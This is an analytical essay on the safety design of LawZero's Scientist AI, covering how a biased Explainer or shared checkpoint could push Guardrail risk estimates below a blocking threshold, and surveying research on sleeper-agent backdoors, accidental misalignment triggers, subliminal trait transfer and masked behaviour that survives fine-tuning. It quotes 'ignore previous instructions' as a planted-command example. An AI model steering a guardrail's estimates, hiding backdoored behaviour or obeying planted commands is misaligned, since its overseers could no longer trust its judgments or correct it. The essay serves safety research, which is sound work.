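LawZero sets a lower safety standard for the Explainer than for the Predictor, which judges the Explainer's proposals, so it would tolerate the advocate's text. Fornasiere and colleagues support this lower standard with a comparison to the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy checker can benefit from the advice of a powerful, untrusted source.

According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), an estimate that averages over sampled hidden text approximates the same probability whichever sampler is used. The usual method is to divide each score by the sampler's probability of drawing that text. In the first table, the total probability of the outcome is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. Suppose a biased Explainer writes the advocate's text 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. The corrected scores are 0.6, 0.0375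 and 0.1, and their average, weighted by how often the Explainer writes each text, is still 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.0375 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10.

However, the bias cancels only on average. Five draws from this Explainer miss the ammonia leak 59% of the time, and in those cases the estimate averages about 0.044, less than half the correct figure. If the Explainer never proposes the leak, the estimate settles at 0.04 no matter how many draws the system makes, because a neutral judge can only weigh the explanations it is given.

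Requiring the Explainer to consider whether people's claims are true gives some protection against omissions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a plausible-looking rationale that does not support its conclusion will conflict with the Predictor's other probabilities, and that training will penalize the conflict. They acknowledge that a goal-seeking process in the Predictor's weights could still produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

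A biased Explainer can also do harm without affecting the Predictor's probability. The system may show users the Explainer's statements as the reasons for its answer, and a one-sided selection of statements may give them a distorted view of the question even if the probability is right. The lower standard is therefore easier to defend when the system returns only the probability.

### When both components come from one checkpoint

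LawZero's reply requires a neutral Predictor, and it works best when the Predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the Explainer's choice of statements. LawZero plans to train the Predictor from random weights, which should help with both. A builder who fine-tunes both components from the same downloaded model has less reason to expect a neutral Predictor or unrelated mistakes. If the builder uses LoRA for both, the components will share all of that model's original weights.

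In another invented example, an agent wants to run a script on a company's records, and the Guardrail estimates the risk of serious data loss. The risk is 2% if the statement "The agent has already tested the script on a copy" is true and 13% if it is false. The right probability for the statement is 8%, so the overall risk is about 12%. But suppose the checkpoint has learned from its training text to assume such precautions, and the Predictor gives the statement a probability of 80%. The estimated risk is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 13%, or about 4%.

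Suppose the Explainer can choose among 100 statements of this kind, each with a correct probability of 8%. The Predictor overestimates the probability of five of them, as just described, and is correct on the other 95. The risk without the script is 1%, and the Guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds by 2 or more. The system averages over many proposals.

| How the Explainer chooses | Proposals that hit an overrated statement | Average risk estimate | Increase in log-odds | Result |
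|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the Predictor's errors | 5% | 11.7% | 2.6 | Blocked |
| In proportion to the Predictor's probabilities | 34% | 9.4% | 2.3 | Blocked |
| The same, plus a shared habit of writing those five | 70% | 6.6% | 1.9 | Allowed |

In the second row, the Explainer proposes some statements too often because it is trained on the Predictor's probabilities, which overrate them. This would happen whatever weights the Explainer started from. The third row adds the effect of starting both components from the same checkpoint. It assumes that the checkpoint writes the five statements 4.4 times as often as the others, and that training has not removed this tendency. Neither component has to pursue a goal for the Explainer to propose these statements too often.

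The Scaffold could catch some of these errors by comparing the estimates from different sets of statements. If 70% of the proposals are bad, the chance that ten in a row are all bad is about 3%, so the highest of ten estimates would usually be close to 12%. Acting on the highest estimate would also block more harmless actions. This check fails if the Predictor understates the risk whatever the Explainer proposes, because all ten estimates would then be too low.

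The comparison with proof checking is weakest on this point. A proof checker applies fixed rules that a misleading proof cannot change. The Predictor learns its judgments, and if it learned them from the same text as the Explainer, it may overrate the kinds of arguments that the checkpoint tends to write.

Starting the Explainer and Predictor from the same pretrained checkpoint could also weaken the audit that LawZero expects the Explainer's output to allow. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the Predictor can put its knowledge into words, an explanation involving a hidden agent should appear among the sampled statements, where people can inspect it. But a checkpoint that gives too low a probability to "this chatbot is manipulating the user" may also rarely write that statement. The rule about including people's claims would not help if nobody in the conversation had made that claim. The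 Explainer also supplies hidden statements for the Predictor's training, so its omissions could affect what the Predictor learns, in addition to any traits that pass between models through generated data.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because neither LawZero paper reports measurements of shared errors. The two components train on different tasks, which might make their errors differ, and most shared errors would be unrelated to harm. Using checkpoints from different developers would probably reduce the shared errors but not eliminate them, since developers train on much of the same public text.

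A builder could measure the problem on questions with known answers by comparing the Predictor's error rate on statements from its own Explainer with its error rate on statements from people or an unrelated model. If the error rate is clearly higher on its own Explainer's statements, holding the Explainer to a lower standard is not safe for that pair of components.

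## Fine-tuning a language model to give probabilities of statements

The Explainer's proposals help only if the Predictor evaluates them well, and most of the text the Predictor can learn from consists of people making claims. Bengio and colleagues describe how to train a model on such text to estimate the probability that a claim is true. Developers could apply the same steps to a pretrained language model, but its earlier training on raw text may change what it learns from them.

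### From sources to probabilities

The builder first contextualizes every source by sorting its contents into facts, written in factual syntax, and records of what someone said. In *AI SAFETY* (2026), Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that states on a particular date that its product is safe. The claim enters the data only as a statement the company made.

Some sentences are neither true nor false, so they are rewritten as statements about the person who expressed them. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'", and "Red is the best color" becomes a statement about someone's preference. Moral claims are handled the same way, so the builder doesn't have to decide whether "torture is wrong" has a truth value. A command planted in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions", becomes a statement that the page's author wrote it, which should make the Predictor less likely to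 follow the command.

The border between the two kinds of record is less clear than these examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact that belongs in factual syntax, but they also want scientific theories recorded as claims, so that the Predictor can weigh rival theories. A person or program has to decide when a claim counts as verified, and a wrong decision is harmful because training treats anything in factual syntax as settled.

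Each recorded claim then brings in a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim, X, is "This heater is safe", and the prior probability of X is 0.5. A, an independent laboratory, reports that a heater is safe with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. B, the manufacturer, advertises it as safe with probability 0.9 either way. (These figures and the others in this section's examples are invented.)

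The hidden variable lets the network learn from the laboratory's report. If the network raises its probability for X from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the report rises from 0.50 to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The advertisement has a probability of 0.9 whatever probability the network gives X, so the network learns nothing about X from it.

Fitting the report alone would push the probability of X all the way to 1, so the training objective also has to respect the prior. Bengio and colleagues do not give a formula for such an objective, but they describe training as the removal of inconsistencies among the network's probabilities. Here, the posterior after the laboratory's report is

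P(X | A asserts X) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the network answers 0.9 instead, its numbers break Bayes' rule. The probability of the report times the probability of X given the report is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while the prior probability of X times the probability of the report given X is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and training penalizes the difference.

When the manufacturer also speaks, every term gains a factor of 0.9, which cancels:

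P(X | A and B assert X) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.8

If the manufacturer makes no claim, the factor is 0.1 and cancels too. No record contains a statement that the manufacturer's claims are uninformative, so the network has to infer this from other records. For example, direct measurements might show that ten earlier heaters were safe and ten were not, and the manufacturer might have advertised nine from each group as safe.

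Finally, the user submits X in factual syntax and gets a probability back. Fornasiere and colleagues call this "fact mode" and suggest limiting public users to it. They would also stop users from asking about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD, because an accurate answer would amount to instructions for making it.

A model that imitates the assertions behaves very differently. The table compares the posterior with a simple imitator that calls the heater safe as often as the text about it does. The comparison assumes that the laboratory always reports either "safe" or "unsafe".

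| Text about the heater | Posterior for X | Imitator says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: safe | 80% | 100% |
| Laboratory: safe. Manufacturer: safe | 80% | 100% |
| Laboratory: unsafe. Manufacturer: safe | 20% | 50% |
| Laboratory: unsafe. Manufacturer: safe, nine times | 20% | 90% |

A real base model does better than this because it can distinguish an advertisement from a test report, but its answer then depends on which kind of document it is continuing.

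The posterior depends on the network's estimate of each source, and trusting an interested source slightly too much can make a large difference when that source repeats itself. Suppose the network wrongly learns that the manufacturer calls unsafe heaters safe only 80% of the time, and treats the manufacturer's nine advertisements as independent. Each advertisement then multiplies the odds of X by 0.9/0.8, or by about 2.9 for all nine, which raises the probability in the last row of the table from 20% to 42%.

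### What pretraining on raw text changes

A pretrained network has probably already learned from the advertisements, without any labels. Suppose it starts fine-tuning with a probability of 0.9 for X, because nine in ten statements in its pretraining data called the heater safe. Even if it then updates perfectly on the laboratory's report of "unsafe", the odds only fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%, when the right answer is 20%. Contextualizing the fine-tuning data corrects what the network learns from that data, but not what it learned in pretraining.

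Enough training should remove the error, but the builder may not be able to do that much training, particularly for claims that appear in only a few records.

A deeper problem is that fine-tuning may attach the wrong meaning to factual syntax. A base model already represents many kinds of writers, some careful and authoritative. The records in factual syntax would read much like their work, so the easiest adjustment may be to treat the format as a sign that such a writer wrote the text. The Predictor would then answer "Is X true?" with the probability that a trustworthy source would assert X.

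The two readings give the same answer on most questions. If trustworthy sources are right about 95% of the claims that direct measurements settle, and 1% of the training records are direct measurements, the readings differ on about one record in 2,000. Fine-tuning would favor the right reading, but perhaps only weakly.

The probability that careful writers would give can differ from the one the evidence supports on questions where they are wrong, silent or discreet. For example, the evidence in a company's accounts might support a 40% probability that its chief executive committed fraud. Careful writers rarely say such a thing without proof, partly because they could be sued. A Predictor that imitates them might answer 5%, and that answer would partly reflect their wish to avoid a lawsuit. A Guardrail with the same fault could underestimate the probability of accusations in general, including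 the accusation that an AI agent is deceiving its user.

Christiano and colleagues (2021) described a closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it internally represents as true when training can only check answers that people can evaluate. There is some reason to hope that pretrained models have something better to report than their answers. According to Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Burns and colleagues found knowledge in language models' internal activity that may be more consistent than the models' answers, though later work by Farquhar and colleagues found this knowledge hard to extract.

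### The assumptions behind factual syntax

Bengio and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all training data are claims, so factual syntax might fail to carry over to subjects where the network has rarely seen it. They reply that the hidden variables give the network practice with factual syntax in every subject, because for each claim it must give a probability that the claim is true. Measurements and proofs provide a more direct signal in the subjects that have them.

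This shows that the network will be trained on the format, but not that it will learn the intended meaning. To argue that it will, they rely on two assumptions, which they describe as premises to test, not proven results.

Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior typically include hidden facts about the world that are central to their explanations of the data. One argument for it is that a single fact can explain many statements. Suppose a toxicology paper, a poison center's log, a worried forum post and several translations all state that compound C is toxic. A model without that fact needs a separate account of each statement. The prior favors shorter descriptions, so if the separate accounts took 50 more bits, the model with the fact would start with an advantage of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Another argument is that facts constrain each other, whereas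 two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said will both still be true.

The economy argument works well against a model that explains each source separately. It is weaker against a model with a single variable for respectable opinion, since "careful people consider C toxic" also explains the paper, the log and the post together. Telling fact from opinion requires cases where opinion lagged behind the facts, such as a compound that everyone considered safe until measurements showed it was toxic. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that states of the world usually cause people's beliefs, so a model that includes the fact also explains why the opinion exists and why it changed.

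The argument that a hidden meaning has to "earn back" its extra description length concerns the ideal posterior, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained network that already has a representation of respectable opinion. Reusing that representation may take only a small change to the weights, even if a model built on facts would be shorter overall. The argument therefore seems less reassuring for a pretrained network.

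Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have semantic coverage of the statements that matter. A Predictor has semantic coverage if it does not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data warrant it. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

This would protect a Guardrail even if the Predictor never settled on the right meaning. Suppose a proposed action has a 30% chance of harm, respectable sources would put it at 2%, and the baseline is 1%. A Predictor that gives both readings equal weight outputs 16%, which is 2.9 above the baseline in log-odds. That exceeds a threshold of 2, so the Guardrail blocks the action. A Predictor that puts all its weight on the respectable sources' reading outputs 2%, which is only 0.7 above the baseline, so the Guardrail allows the action.

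Bengio and colleagues support Assumption 4.11 partly by pointing to the language skills of existing models. They acknowledge that these skills do not guarantee that a sentence in factual syntax refers to the right thing, and they rely on semantic anchoring, a statement's many links to the rest of the data, to supply the meaning. Starting from a pretrained model helps because the network already knows most paraphrases and translations, so it might need much less contextualized data to connect them. But it also makes the network more likely to settle early on one reading of a statement and be confident in it.

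They also argue that drift in meaning is dangerous only if it leans consistently toward the harm in question, which they expect to be rare. Random misunderstandings probably would not lean consistently in that direction, but a persona's habitual discretion might.

### Experiments with labeled sources

The experiment closest to contextualized training used random strings in place of named sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a database of 4,000 famous people, replaced the names with random aliases, and fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the people's lives. The training text also contained definitions made of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so the answer to what xyz did was "Queen", while definitions with another tag never agreed with them.

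The researchers then fine-tuned the model only on definitions of new aliases. All the new definitions were correct, and half of the informative ones carried the tag that had been unreliable before. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag. The training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags, so the second stage did not reward this difference.

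The effect appeared in models from several other families, became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. A much smaller network trained from random weights on a toy number task also showed the effect, but weakly. Pretraining therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may help.

This is encouraging for contextualization because it shows that a network can learn which sources to rely on and apply this to claims that nothing else in the data confirms. Several details are less encouraging for a builder who wants to separate "source S said X" cleanly from "X is true".

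- The model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions, even though doing so hurt its answers. The researchers suggest that names and aliases became associated simply by appearing together. In a separate test with "is" and "is not" as the tags, the wording made no difference to questions about a person's attributes, such as country. Recording that the Flat Earth Society stated something may still make the statement itself a little more likely.
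- When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. It may mean that a network takes unfamiliar sources at face value by default.
- When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the true definitions from the unreliable tag. The source's reputation outweighed the evidence about the particular claim.
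- The effect largely depended on the name coming last in the definition. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". It also suggests testing whether "A stated that X" and "X, according to A" teach the network the same thing.

A further test used a simple classifier to look for the source in the model's internal activity. With the standard word order, the classifier could not identify which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. The tag had apparently changed how strongly the model learned the definition without leaving an accessible record of the definition's source. A Predictor that works this way would have trouble revising its estimates after a source turned out to be dishonest.

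The experiment cannot show whether factual syntax marks truth or just accepted opinion. A tag counted as reliable if its definitions agreed with the rest of the training text, so a source that repeated a common mistake would also have counted as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make false claims appear supported. A useful follow-up would include one source that agrees with most of the text but conflicts with direct measurements, and another that agrees with the measurements but conflicts with most of the text.

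Marks and colleagues pointed out, in discussing emergent misalignment, that training on insecure code causes little broader misalignment when the prompts ask for insecure code. Researchers call the deliberate use of such requests inoculation prompting. Attributing statements to their speakers could work similarly, because a plea for survival labeled as a character's line is weak evidence about how the network itself should answer.

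The comparison also suggests a limit, because the model still learns to write insecure code when asked. The request ties the behavior to a context but doesn't remove it. A Predictor trained on attributed pleas might likewise still answer in the character's voice when a query resembles the attributed records. Labels also affect only what the network learns from labeled text, and its original pretraining text had no labels.

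LawZero does not appear to have published a test of contextualized training. Its research page lists three works, and the only experiment among them examines whether language models can detect noise added to their internal activity. The page omits the July 2026 paper, but that paper reports no experiments either. Fornasiere and colleagues write that evaluation of each component is under way at increasing scales.

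### Traits passed on by the rewriting model

Contextualizing a large corpus by hand is impossible, so Bengio and colleagues plan to automate it. A language model is the obvious tool, but using one gives the Predictor another way to inherit agency, even if the Predictor is trained from random weights.

People could find some of what a rewriting model passes on by comparing its records with the sources. For example, if the model mistook the manufacturer's advertisement for a verified test result and wrote "This heater is safe" in factual syntax, the Predictor would learn to give that statement a probability near 1, whatever the laboratory found. The model might make this mistake more often with sources it favors. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind and recommend checks for suspicious records.

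A subtler possibility comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), introduced the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the trait and answers questions about its favorite animal with lines like "Purrfect!"

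Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with public weights. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B. Filtering the data for mentions of cats would not help, because the numbers contain none.

A short calculation suggests why it should matter whether teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose they do, and some further training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount a, which produces the trait. On any given text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Ja, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. One step of training the student to match the teacher, with squared error as the loss, shifts the student's weights in the direction JᵀJa. The overlap between this shift and a is

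aᵀJᵀJa = |Ja|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, training the student to match the teacher on any text either moves it toward the trait or leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects unrelated differences, and there is no reason to expect the student's shift to resemble a. The calculation covers only small changes and a simplified form of training. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt is a somewhat different case, although the student's weights would produce the same trait under the same prompt.

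This matters for a builder who follows the earlier advice to start from a base model. They would naturally use the chat version of the same model to rewrite the data, because it follows instructions well. The chat version is the base model plus the changes from chat training, as in the calculation, so the Predictor could pick up some of the chat model's sycophancy from records that contain no flattery.

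It is unknown how large the effect would be. In the number experiments, the teacher chose every token of the training data. A rewriting model would copy most of its text from the source and choose only the attribution and a few connecting words, so each record should carry much less of the model's character. But a contextualized corpus would contain far more records. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, updating all the weights may avoid the effect. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover the GPT results.

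The precautions are fairly easy to take. A builder can get the rewriting model and the Predictor's starting weights from different developers, have ordinary code insert the source and date, and require the rewriting model to quote claims word for word. These precautions are harder to apply to the Explainer, because it has to choose nearly every word of its hidden statements. Sharing a checkpoint between the Explainer and the Predictor is therefore even riskier.

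## Whether later fine-tuning removes what earlier training put in

Choosing the rewriting model carefully can keep new traits out of a Predictor, but it doesn't affect traits already in the starting weights. For those, the builder depends on inference-only fine-tuning, which can correct the Predictor's answers to the queries it covers. The fine-tuning might change the process inside the network that produced the old answers, or it might leave that process in place and train the network to override it.

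### What each possibility predicts

The difference matters mainly for queries outside the training set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model reading a manipulative conversation tends to answer as the manipulator would. The builder fine-tunes it on conversations of up to 20 turns until its estimates match the posterior. In deployment, the Guardrail meets a conversation of 200 turns. The chance of harm is 30% if the chatbot's next reply goes out and 1% if it does not, while the manipulator would put it at 2% either way. A simple picture of the network's answer for the reply is

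answer = (1 − g) × 30% + g × 2%

where g is the weight the network gives to the manipulator's view in that context. Fine-tuning has driven g to zero for conversations of up to 20 turns. If it removed the tendency, g stays near zero at 200 turns too. The answer may still be wrong because long conversations are unfamiliar, but it has no reason to lean in the manipulator's favor. If fine-tuning only masked the tendency, the network has learned something like "ignore the manipulator in short conversations", and g might be 0.9 at 200 turns. The answer is then 4.8%. That is an increase of 1.6 in log-odds over a 1% baseline, so a Guardrail with a threshold of 2 lets the reply through.

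If fine-tuning only masks the old behavior, that behavior should also return when a query resembles the text from which the network learned it, and a little further training in the old direction should restore it much faster than a network without that history could learn it. Researchers have mostly relied on this relearning test. Outsiders cannot retrain a deployed Predictor, so fast relearning is not itself a danger, but it is evidence that something survived in the weights. It also matters because LawZero's design lets new records enter the dataset for later training runs.

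A builder wants fine-tuning to remove only part of what earlier training put in. A Predictor needs a model of how manipulators write in order to recognize one, but it should lose the tendency to answer as one. Many experiments on removal have instead targeted an ability or a type of output.

### Evidence that old behavior persists

Some of the clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to control everything the networks learned. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small network to count letters in a string, with 99.9% of the counting questions about the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The network could solve this by learning to count "b", or by counting "a" as before and adding one.

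The fine-tuned network learned the shortcut and did well on new strings only when they had the same pattern. Deleting between 5 and 15 of its neurons restored its ability to count "a", and a simple classifier could still read the number of "a"s from its internal activity. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition to an old ability a wrapper. The network learned to count "b" properly only when some training strings broke the pattern and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was high enough. The two rates tested were a hundredth and a tenth of the pretraining rate.

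A Predictor could take a similar shortcut with factual syntax. It could keep its old tendency to write like a trustworthy source and add a small correction for the new format.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The most effective of three fine-tuning methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The 12% may partly reflect mistakes by the classifier used to detect twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had twists, depending on the learning rate used earlier, compared with 31% for the control. Fine-tuning had therefore left much of the model's ability to write twists intact.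 The control caught up by 3,000 steps.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this kind of persistence to the amount of data. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and derive an approximate rule for what happens when later training disturbs it:

(size of dataset 1) × (change in fit to dataset 1) ≈ (size of dataset 2) × (change in fit to dataset 2)

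Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to two springs in series, where the stiffer one stretches less. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and fine-tuning used 10 billion (invented figures), a disturbance would change the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, and assumes a particular distribution within each dataset. They name the second assumption as the theory's main limitation.

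Their experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size. In one, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and found it easier to train a later checkpoint back toward an earlier one than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, but the difference was sometimes tiny, with losses of 0.2320 and 0.2327 in one case. In another, they trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive movie reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The drop in performance is weak evidence by itself, because the second round trained the models directly on the opposite behavior. The stronger evidence is that performance fell faster in models trained on more examples in the first round, and that the initial fall was steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

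Unrelated training does not seem to produce the same rebound. Tice and colleagues continued to fine-tune their finished models on multiple-choice questions and Python tasks, to see whether chat training had only suppressed the dispositions from pretraining. The models generally kept choosing bad actions about as often as before, whatever text about AI their pretraining data contained. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore preserve the starting model's dispositions whether or not a builder wants them. Similarly, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites 2025 work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, who found that post-training has more trouble removing behavior learned in pretraining than the reverse.

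### Hidden behavior and accidental triggers

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue was present. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Because the researchers designed the behavior to stay dormant, the result may overstate how hard it is to remove a persona that nobody tried to hide.

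*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that triggers can also form by accident. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests. But even after all 10,000 examples, they misbehaved again when a prompt contained code-related cues, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

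Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when told to answer in a Python template. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. Another experiment mixed fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient with ordinary recipes for other dishes. A version of GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

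Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which an instruction asks for the bad behavior during training. That instruction later triggered the behavior, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

This strengthens the earlier worry that pleas and lies, even when attributed to a speaker, might still lead the Predictor to adopt a character's voice, since the transcripts given to the Guardrail would contain similar attributions. The comparison is loose because the model learned to write the labeled insecure code as its own answer, while a contextualized record is supposed to train the Predictor to explain what someone else wrote.

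In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusals or shorten replies, then fine-tuned all the weights on data that included some examples of the opposite behavior. The subtitle describes the result as "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal", meaning that fine-tuning corrected the outputs without undoing the edits. The edits were small and artificial, so the result shows that masking can happen, not that it usually does.

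### Evidence that training can reverse a behavior

The most optimistic evidence comes from OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text. They compared about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then strengthened or weakened each of these to see whether the model's behavior changed, and identified the ten with the strongest influence.

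The toxic persona feature was the strongest. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several other features were most active on sarcastic text, such as deliberately bad advice.

The researchers then took a GPT-4o model that had learned to misbehave from 6,000 examples of insecure code and tried to correct it by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, the score after the same number of steps was 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers think this suggests that good examples from the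 original subject undo the harmful training more fully, while good examples from another subject mainly stop its effects from spreading.

Other work has also found that misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on ordinary tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sources of good data in three open models and found little misalignment afterward in most pairings, whether or not the two sources were related. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced some near-instant reversals to superficial features of the training data. When the researchers evened out those features without changing the data's meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The standard tests in these studies could also miss the kind of trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found.

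Even a complete reversal might not have removed the bad character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns of internal activity in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights and traced them to pretraining text about villains, domination and harmful agency. If the character came from pretraining, 120 examples of secure code probably returned it to its former strength, which was low in GPT-4o's ordinary conversations. That is enough for a chat model, but a Predictor would still contain a character that the right context can bring out, as it did before the harmful fine-tuning.

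A model's outputs can also look clean after its internal features have changed. When Wang and colleagues made just 5% of the fine-tuning examples bad, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active, although the model's misalignment score was zero. Visible misbehavior appeared only when 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. They also found that harmless data can strengthen a bad disposition. A version of GPT-4o without refusal training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on ordinary text written by people made this more common. Wang and colleagues warn that they showed easy reversal only for this type of misalignment. It may be unusually shallow, since early stopping avoided it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* while keeping 93% of task performance on average.

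In 2025, the researcher Jack Morris tried to undo the chat and reasoning training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and turn it back into something like a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*, he reasoned that a tiny update might be enough if the weights still held most of the pretrained knowledge. The model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base* describes a LoRA adapter on three of the network's layers, with about 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the total. The resulting model continues ordinary text without first writing out a chain of reasoning.

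This shows that a small change can switch off trained behavior in ordinary use. A conversation-like prompt might still bring some of the chat training back, so it does not show that the training is gone. It also supports the view that chat training leaves the base model largely intact. A builder who can obtain only a reasoning model could use this method to get closer to a base model, but should not assume the result is equivalent to a model that never had reward training.

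### Training a network to match a target distribution

None of these experiments used the training signal that a Scientist AI component would have. Lee, Foote and colleagues came closest in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean, and a second model on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, until the loss was close to zero.

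During 500 steps of further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the clean model learned it. A network that started with random weights and was also trained to match the clean model was about as slow as the clean model. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the clean model could add and subtract but had not been trained on multiplication or division.

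The training target was as good as possible because it came from a model that had never had the unwanted ability, and training covered the unwanted subject directly, but the fine-tuned model still kept the ability. This is the strongest evidence that inference-only fine-tuning can hide what is in the weights without removing it.

A disposition may be easier to change than knowledge of a language. Korean made up half of the model's training text, while siding with a manipulator may depend on a much smaller part of the network. The bilingual model also had to act as if it did not know Korean. A Predictor needs its knowledge of manipulators to estimate harm, so training could redirect that knowledge rather than suppress it. Lee and colleagues did not test a disposition, so this remains a guess.

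*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a Bayesian target changes more than outputs. In its task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user over five rounds, learning the user's preferences from earlier choices. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users actually preferred. The Bayesian-trained model matched the ideal assistant's best choice 84% of the time and the other 69%, while the model without fine-tuning was close to the one-in-three chance rate.

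They then used simple classifiers to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. The estimates in the Bayesian-trained model's middle layers were closer to those of the ideal assistant. Transferring them into the other model improved its choices, but not to the same level. This suggests that the training built a usable internal estimate and did not just adjust the final answer. The evidence is partial, since no single layer or token accounted for the effect, and models whose internal estimates were closer to the ideal did not behave measurably more like the ideal assistant. The model was also trained on recommendations, not probabilities, so this was not quite inference-only fine-tuning.

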